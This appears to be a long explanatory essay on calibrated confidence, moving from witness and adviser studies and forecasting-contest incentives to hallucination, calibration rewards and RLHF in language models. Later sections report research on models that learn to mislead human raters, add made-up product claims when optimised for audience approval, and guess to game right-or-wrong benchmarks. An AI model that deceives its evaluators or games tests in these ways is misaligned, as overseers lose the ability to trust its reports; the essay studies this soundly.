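People punish misplaced confidence, sometimes after one error. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this with mock testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

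Readers found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain witness when there was no mistake, but less credible when there was a mistake. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was about as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, and then they favoured the unconfident one. Participants therefore used the witnesses' confidence about a separate matter to judge how far to trust them about the accident.

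The first witness had been "absolutely sure", so participants did not need thirty claims. One error refutes a claim to certainty but hardly counts against a claim to be 90% sure. The experiments therefore show that people react to a flagrant mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They do not show that people can detect the smaller exaggerations that a careful bluffer would choose. The first experiment had only about twelve readers for each transcript, so it gives at best a rough estimate of the effect's size.

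In later work on the same kind of choice between witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that witnesses' credibility depended on whether they had been justified in believing what they said. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. This standard protects an honest witness who was unlucky, but a bluffer can try to exploit it by finding a good excuse.

Judging informants by their calibration also seems to take some maturity. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, both adults and children aged five and six used an informant's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Children of that age are therefore easier than adults to bluff when the bluffer has a record of misplaced confidence.

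Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that the penalty for being wrong helps make confidence persuasive. On their account, a confident speaker accepts a larger loss of trust if the message proves wrong, and listeners believe him because he has accepted that risk. Participants in their experiments received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser and tended to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident adviser more than the confident one.

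In further experiments, some participants chose between advisers who differed in confidence and others between advisers who differed in competence. After the advice failed, advisers who had won participants over with confidence lost more trust than those who had done so with competence, so bad advice alone does not explain the loss. This supports the view that confidence commits the speaker to something, though a participant who withdraws trust in an experiment gives up much less than a homeowner who has to find another roofer.

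### Overconfident people who keep their standing

Research on status in groups points the other way. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, found that people who were more confident of their abilities gained higher status, whether or not their confidence was justified. Other group members were unlikely to find out how able anyone really was, so Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, examined what happens when they do find out. In three studies, group members still viewed someone positively after learning that the person had been overconfident.

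The explanation may lie in how people express their confidence. In *Is overconfidence a social liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had participants judge possible collaborators or advisers who expressed either overconfidence or caution, in words or through their manner. Before learning how these people had performed, participants preferred the overconfident ones in both cases. Afterwards, they thought less of people who had made overconfident statements than of cautious people. But they still preferred those who had only looked confident, except where the confident manner clearly referred to a claim that the results could disprove.

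Tenney, Meikle and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If a roofer says "I'm 95% sure it's the flashing", the homeowner can check his claim in the next storm. If he instead nods, looks her in the eye and reaches for his ladder, she may trust him just as much, but she cannot later point to anything he got wrong. In the repeated-dealing condition, this brings *d* close to zero, and no penalty is then large enough to deter him.

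The finding reconciles most of the experiments, because the witnesses who lost credibility had expressed their confidence in words. It also implies that punishment has limits. If confidence generally persuades more through manner than through stated numbers, as it seemed to in Schwardmann and van der Weele's hiring experiment, much of its effect comes from behaviour that people seldom punish. People who can control their manner can bluff most safely by saying little and looking sure. Trivers's argument for self-deception applies to those who cannot, and the resulting overconfidence would also largely escape punishment.

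### Advisers who compete for clients

Clients who can compare several advisers might drop those who overstate their confidence. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, used a small market to test this. Participants earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser favoured.

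The more confident advisers found more buyers, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. In Moore and Healy's terms, competition increased overprecision. This escalation did not occur when a participant could only accept or reject the advice of a single adviser. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong earlier, but their preference for confidence outweighed this effect of reputation.

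The market had several features that should favour honesty, including repeated rounds, quick results and a choice of advisers. But a buyer in the last round could have seen at most seven earlier results from any adviser, far fewer than the thirty or so needed to judge a claim of 90%. Advisers gained from sales while buyers bore the loss from bad guesses, and an adviser who lost buyers after a mistake had only a few rounds of sales left to lose. A longer market might have rewarded calibration.

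Competition can also make an adviser's confidence depend on his standing as well as his evidence. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for influence over a client who was choosing between lotteries. Advisers varied the confidence they expressed according to their current influence and their performance relative to their rival. A client who wants to learn the odds from an adviser's confidence therefore has to allow for whether he is trying to gain influence or keep it.

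A homeowner who gets quotes from three roofers is like Radzevick and Moore's buyers. Choosing the most confident roofer gives all three a reason to sound more confident next time.

### What an honesty norm needs

A norm of honest confidence could restrain people even where no single client has much power over them. *Nudging enforcers*, which reports an experiment on what leads people to punish liars, distinguishes what most people do from what most people approve of, the two components of any social norm. For confidence, the two can easily differ. Homeowners may disapprove of exaggeration and still assume that every roofer exaggerates. If so, they will take a roofer's honest 70% to mean that he is right half the time.

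To enforce such a norm, people have to learn how claims turned out. They can't if the claim was too vague to be wrong, as with "it's very likely something around the chimney", or if nobody acted on it. If a homeowner rejects one roofer's diagnosis and hires another who replaces half the roof, the leak stops, but nobody learns whether the first roofer was right.

Clients also need records of both what people claimed and what happened. A homeowner with one leak every ten years would take 300 years to collect thirty results from one roofer, but thirty neighbours could collect them in a season or two. Ordinary reviews record whether the client was satisfied but seldom how sure the roofer claimed to be. They therefore usually can't show whether a roofer with a 70% success rate is incompetent or takes on difficult leaks and honestly tells each client that the odds are 70%.

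Finally, someone has to act on the record. A homeowner who reads it and hires a better-calibrated roofer serves her own interest, as the attacking wasp does. The neighbours who compiled it spent their time mainly for others' benefit, so each would prefer to leave the work to the rest. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their argument, and write that a full account would have to explain why enforcement is itself evolutionarily stable. A business that profits from good records could compile them instead. An insurer that pays for failed repairs, for example, sees many outcomes and loses money when it trusts the wrong roofer.

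It is less clear whether better records or harsher penalties would do more to keep signals honest. In the repeated-dealing condition, doubling *d* has the same effect as doubling *v*. But in simulations of outsiders who imitate a group's signals, *Shibboleth* found that recognition of dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than their cost did. Harsher penalties also fall on honest people who look dishonest through bad luck, whereas longer records make that mistake rarer.

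Sanctions can also lead people to understate their confidence. If clients resent overstatement but forgive understatement, as they do with the used-car dealer, a roofer who is 90% sure can protect himself by saying "maybe 70%". He will seldom disappoint anyone, but a homeowner deciding whether to order the whole repair at once will know less than he could have told her. Preventing this requires penalizing reports that are too low as well as those that are too high, and that takes a more exact rule than most clients' sense of having been let down.

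## Scored confidence: forecasting contests and language models graded on correctness

The Brier score penalises understated as well as overstated confidence, whereas disappointed clients seldom punish understatement. An organiser who collects many probability forecasts can score every one, so forecasters can't avoid being checked by being vague or having a short record. But if only the forecaster with the best score wins anything, scoring every forecast doesn't keep the reports honest.

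### When only the best score wins

Suppose two forecasters both believe that there is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday, and the one with the lower Brier penalty wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin toss decides the winner. If one reports 71% instead, she has the lower penalty whenever it rains, so she wins 70% of the time. The extra point adds only 0.0001 to her average penalty, and this increase doesn't matter to her because the prize depends only on whose penalty is lower.

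Her rival can reply with 72%, and she with 73%, until both report 100% and tie again. A forecaster who then reported any lower figure would win only when it stayed dry, 30% of the time. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to report 100%. Each still wins half the time, so neither gains by exaggerating. The organiser, who wanted to know the chance of rain, is worse off because both now claim certainty. The forecasters' average penalty has risen from 0.21 to 0.30.

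Forecasters who disagree are also tempted to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of occurring and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not occur, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 90%, she can win if it does occur, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

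Most forecasters care about their score as well as their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled people who are paid under a proper scoring rule and also value doing better than a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. In the rain example, both forecasters claim certainty if winning is worth at least as much to them as a 0.45 reduction in the Brier penalty. A forecaster who switched to 70% would lower her average penalty by 0.09, but she would also lower her chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

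Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that competition can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. They are bluffing, since their private confidence is accurate. Someone who understands the contest can sometimes correct for the exaggeration, but not in the rain example, because two forecasters who both believed 60% would also report 100%.

Contests of this kind are common because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and takes less work to administer. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs one each year on US college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

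### More rivals and more events

With many rivals, forecasters still go to extremes, but not all to the same one, because everyone who claims 100% shares the chance of winning. Suppose ten forecasters all believe the chance of rain is 70%. If seven claim 100% and three claim 0%, each has a 10% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched sides would have a smaller chance, because one more person would be sharing that side's chance of winning, and anyone who reported a figure in between would never be closest to the result. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, proved that when enough equally informed forecasters compete, they all report 0% or 100%, and the share reporting 100% approaches the event's true probability as their number grows.

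If it rains, the winner is one of the seven, although the other nine contestants had the same information and judged it equally well. The average of the ten reports is still 70%, so an organiser could learn that figure from all the reports together but not from any single one. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* describes a similar benefit when people forecast a quantity and the closest one wins. In that model, contestants exaggerate what they privately know, which makes the crowd's forecast more accurate than if they had all been honest. Neither benefit helps an organiser who wants to hire the best forecaster.

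*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a forecaster who is far better than the rest does better to understate her confidence. This contradicts many organisers' assumption that honesty is the best strategy once a contest covers enough events. Suppose she correctly gives one outcome a 90% chance in each of ten independent events, while her only rival knows nothing and always reports 50%. If she reports 90%, she beats him when more than seven events turn out as she expects. If she reports 70%, she needs only more than six. With ties broken by a coin toss, hedging raises her chance of winning from about 96% to 99%.

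The hedge lowers her average score but makes it less variable, which suits someone in the lead. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead, while the losing team takes long shots. They also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and neither can predict the outcomes or the other's reports too well.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

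Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest without an element of chance can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Such a contest has only a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must serve her as well as the true one. They therefore proposed a lottery, called ELF, in which a better score brings a better chance of the prize. If *R* is one minus the Brier penalty, each of *n* forecasters wins a single-event contest with probability

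1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own *R* − average *R* of the others).

In the rain example, two honest forecasters each have a 50% chance of winning. If one of them instead reports a 100% chance of rain, her chance of winning becomes 54.5% when it rains and 24.5% when it doesn't, for an average of 45.5%. The other forecaster's score affects her chance of winning but not which report is best for her, so she should report what she would if the organiser paid her for her own score alone.

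The disadvantage is that luck strongly affects who wins. Among ten forecasters, even one with a perfect score wins at most 20% of the time. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

The better forecaster's chance of winning may rise slowly with the number of events. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always reports 70% while the other always reports 50%. If the higher total score won and neither changed her reports, the better forecaster would have a 95% chance of winning after about 60 events. With the lotteries, she wins each one only 52% of the time and needs about 1,700 events to reach the same 95% chance. Honest scoring therefore works when organisers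 pay each forecaster for her own score. When they select by rank, they have to accept either distorted reports or a good deal of luck in who wins.

### Why a language model guesses

Developers also use tests to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these tests count only whether the answer is right and do not ask for a probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading rewards models for guessing. They asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

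Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a developer fits a model to a large body of text. They show that this process leads to errors even if the text contains none. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from false ones, but no pattern in the text helps it do this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the text roughly indicates how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

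A model that makes such errors can still be well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse afterwards. Developers could also use post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, to teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests discourage developers from doing so.

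If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess never scores below "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the rest scores 60. The one that guesses scores about 70 but gives about 30 wrong answers, which makes it worse for a user who can't tell which answers are guesses.

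Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still have rated "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They thought a separate test for hallucination would do little as long as most of the prominent tests reward guessing.

They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* with every question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

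*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold | Deduction for an error | Average score at 30% | Average score at 70% | Average score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the deduction at a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula yields 3.) With a threshold of 50%, the guessing model in the example falls from 70 points to 40, while the cautious one still scores 60.

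Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. A model can then do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the one stated. If the threshold is hidden, some deductions favour models that answer readily and others favour models that often abstain, and developers can keep arguing about which deduction is fair.

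### How much does the grading explain?

The mathematics shows that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading, but not how much this grading contributes to hallucination in actual models. To measure this, researchers would have to train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare the results. The explanation also depends on how strongly developers tune their models to these tests, which cannot be determined from a survey of grading rules.

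Models make some errors with high confidence rather than by guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that assigns 95% probability to a popular myth will state it under almost any confidence threshold. Like proper scoring rules, deductions for wrong answers discourage bluffing but do not directly correct overconfidence.

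The same paper notes that a test may reject a valid answer because its list of accepted answers is incomplete. The model then loses one point under right-or-wrong grading, but ten under a 90% confidence threshold. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of right answers, a model facing that threshold would need a nearly 95% chance of being right, rather than 90%, to gain by answering.

Models may also fail to follow the stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to answer if its measured confidence was above 38.6%, which would be the right policy if an error lost 0.63 points. When given a threshold, the model abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it gave too little weight to its own confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66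 percentage points in the threshold. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that changing the instructions won't produce the ideal policy without further training.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. The scheme would deduct the same number of points for a wrong date in a biography as for a wrong dose in a prescription, and a model can express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. They defend the scheme as a practical improvement on tests that don't reward admitting ignorance.

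### A reward for accuracy and calibration

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer many questions and adjusts it so that answers which earn a high reward become more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty:

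reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)².

A right answer thus earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, and the model's average score is then *p*². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore scores higher, so the scoring rule gives no incentive to choose a worse answer in order to look calibrated.

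The Brier penalty alone would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If the best available answer has a 60% chance of being right, an honest model incurs an average penalty of 0.24. It could reduce this to zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the deliberate error earns nothing. Damani and colleagues show that the same approach works with other proper scoring rules as long as their penalties have a limit. The logarithmic rule's penalty has no limit, and if it replaced the Brier penalty here, the honest answer would earn −0.07 on average, less than the deliberate error.

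The combined reward can be derived by averaging over the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose an examiner draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 and uses the lower one as the threshold, and a model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is above it. Averaged over all possible thresholds, the model's score is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if its answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong, which are the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. The combined reward therefore tests the model's confidence at every level, not just whether it is above or below a single threshold.

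### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

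They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the groups. A perfect score is zero, and the second roofer in the first section would score 0.18.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
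| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model was wrong 37% of the time on the familiar task and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. Reporting 100% confidence on every answer would produce the same figures. The reward did not directly encourage this, since the model stated its confidence only when the researchers tested it later, but it also gave no incentive to express doubt.

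The results only partly support the claim that right-or-wrong training harms calibration. On the familiar task, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. It rose only on the new tasks, where the model's accuracy hardly changed. The pretrained model was also badly overconfident to begin with. This need not contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which concern the probabilities a model assigns internally. Damani and colleagues measured the confidence the model stated in writing, which can be poorly calibrated even if its internal probabilities are well calibrated.

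The model trained with the combined reward wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so the analysis itself might have produced the improvement. To test this, Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write a similar analysis. Its calibration error on the familiar task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had an error of just 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

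In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same. A version first trained on 500 worked examples was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%.

Better confidence reports also helped in combining answers. The researchers had a model answer the same question many times, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence gave a more accurate result than a simple majority vote.

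*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule, which sets the reward to the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses twice as much as one at 90%, whereas under the Brier score it loses only about a fifth more. Damani and colleagues object that rewards for calibration alone may teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this by having the model answer first and then rewarding only its choice of a confidence from 0 to 10, so the model cannot improve its reward by changing the answer.

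They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions, then tested it on medical exam questions and everyday common-sense questions. Besides calibration, they measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance would give 50%.

| Test | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Right answer ranked higher, before | Right answer ranked higher, after |
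|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 | 59% | 86% |
| Medical exam | 0.45 | 0.11 | 51% | 66% |
| Common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 | 54% | 64% |

Accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 63%. On the common-sense questions, the model became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence was no closer to its actual accuracy, so a user would have to learn how to interpret it. After the same training, calibration error was 0.03 in a newer Llama model and 0.15 in a small Qwen model.

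Both teams found that calibration carried over only partly to new tasks. Damani and colleagues report that the remaining error was often high and that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. All the models had between three and nine billion parameters, so the experiments do not show how well the method works on much larger ones. The training also needs questions with known answers, because the reward depends on checking the model's answers.

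### Leaderboards as contests

Developers publish test results on leaderboards, which rank language models by score. Any claim that these rankings recreate the forecasting contest is an inference, because the contest models describe people who report probabilities, not companies that train language models. Competition for rank is not needed to explain why language models guess, since under right-or-wrong grading even a developer with no competitors would get a higher score from a model that never abstained.

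Rank would matter more if tests began to deduct points for errors. Suppose a model is ten points behind the leader, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, and 20 questions remain, each of which the model has a 70% chance of getting right. If it abstains, as it should, it stays in second place. If it answers all 20, it loses four points on average but has about a 4% chance of overtaking the leader. A developer who cares only about first place would prefer a model that takes the risk, while the leader's developer might prefer one that is too cautious.

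This temptation is probably weaker than in a contest to forecast one Saturday's rain. On a test with thousands of questions, luck seldom closes a large gap, and a developer who sells a model also cares how well it works. But close rivals could still gain by being slightly bolder. Leaderboard operators could choose the winner by lottery, as Witkowski and colleagues propose for forecasters, but few readers would want a ranking that partly reflects chance. The operators could more easily publish each model's error rate at several thresholds, so users could choose a model to suit the risks they face.

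Selection can also undo training for honest confidence. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model with the combined reward, which favours stating true confidence, and then releases the version that scores highest on a right-or-wrong test. That choice favours any version that happens to guess where the others abstain, so users get more wrong answers.

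## Language models rewarded for being preferred

Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to word a complaint or whether a contract looks fair, have no reference answer to check against, so developers cannot reward correctness and instead ask people which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives higher scores to answers raters are likely to prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. A common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model to the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

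A slight preference among raters can produce a strong tendency in the language model. Suppose that raters who see two equally good answers choose the more assured one 55% of the time. The usual formula gives the probability that a rater prefers the first answer as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's, so the reward model learns to score the assured answer 0.2 higher. A language model trained only to maximise the score would then use the assured wording every time, and would gain the same 0.2 whether its answer was right or wrong.

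### Do raters and reward models favour confidence?

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like emphatic certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four collections of rated answers for expressions of both. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. But phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, and plain statements did best.

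These differences are small, and some may be reasonable. People who know less tend to hedge more, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because the answers were worse. Zhou and colleagues kept answer quality from affecting the scores when they tested a reward model trained on the same collections. They gave it questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

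Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models pairs of answers that were identical except for a confidence score. One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. The test was somewhat artificial, because the rating data that reward models ordinarily learn from seldom include numerical confidence.

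The bias also appears with verbal hedges and in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones that rank near the top of a standard comparison. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

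Language models trained on such scores express more confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of GPT-3 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Leng and colleagues asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before the training and concentrated near the top afterwards. When they ran preference training themselves, accuracy generally improved but calibration got worse.

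### How far users trust the answers

An assured tone can do harm because users tend not to discount it. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, each with only the opening of an assistant's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, but only about 10% of the time when it was doubtful. They relied on plain openings about as often as emphatic ones. Users can therefore trust a model as if it had claimed to be certain when it has said nothing about its confidence, much as people can trust a human adviser who looks sure and says little.

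Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own answer probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

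On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The experimenters had chosen many questions on which the models were unsure, so people who judged by a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated it here. Longer explanations raised people's trust but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions doesn't explain this effect, because the experimenters varied length separately.

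Participants responded sensibly to words such as "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the probability the model gave its answer. They kept only the trials in which the two matched, and in those trials people judged the answers more accurately. This is evidence that better wording would help, although no participant used a system that always worded its answers this way.

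Other displays of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations between pieces of information led people to check fewer outside sources.

Experience only partly corrects overtrust. In a game Zhou and colleagues designed, 25 new players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. They learned the result after every round. When the assistant's wording always matched its accuracy, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the assistant was emphatically wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and then perfectly reliable for 30. Players made the right choice in only 86% of those last 30 rounds. A third group,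 whose assistant instead expressed needless doubt five times, recovered to 98%.

Raters can be misled too, and their choices supply the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on the known right answers. Rewarding correctness improved the answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval rose much more under the imperfect reward, but evaluators also accepted a larger share of wrong answers, because the preference training had partly taught the model to persuade them.

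### Competition for an audience

Companies may also train models on what attracts customers, voters or readers. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. A model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty readers with different biographies, who chose between the messages, and the model trained on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The procedure is close to ordinary preference training, with the audience in place of the raters.

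El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material. The table gives the results for the models that learned from comments. The last two columns count misrepresentation in sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages.

| Task | Model | Contests won by the trained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
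|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, but in one case a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated readers judged only the messages, so a false detail could win them over without counting against the seller. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalize made-up details.

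The percentages in the paper's abstract make the effect look larger and more uniform than it is. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches in 1,024, while Qwen's 189% rise in social-media disinformation is an increase from 17 posts to 49. The 6.3% gain in sales that the abstract reports alongside the 14% rise came from a different version, trained without comments. El and Zou repeated the grading three times, which shows how much the grader varied but not how much results would vary between training runs.

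They also repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education and income instead of biographies. The trained models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again increased. But disinformation in the election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehood. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

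Other experiments give mixed results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded business success raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, within the range of chance. The training lasted just 50 steps, so a longer run might have had more effect. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that AI agents bidding against one another lied more when they were explicitly allowed to, but did not win more often.

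None of this directly measures confidence. The silicone claim could be a bluff if the model had some internal record that the material was unknown, or a sincere error if it did not. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise distinguishes between deception and hallucination as sources of fabrication. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of the model's estimate that does not rely on what it tells its audience.

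### The report or the underlying estimate?

Researchers have two such measures. One is the answer probability, the chance the model assigns to each possible answer just before writing one. The other is an internal readout, usually a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activity inside the network. Researchers fit the weights on questions they have already marked, so that the sum predicts whether an answer will be right.

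Preference training affects answer probabilities. GPT-4's became less reliable after RLHF, although its average score on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0% (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated after pretraining but significantly overconfident after later training.

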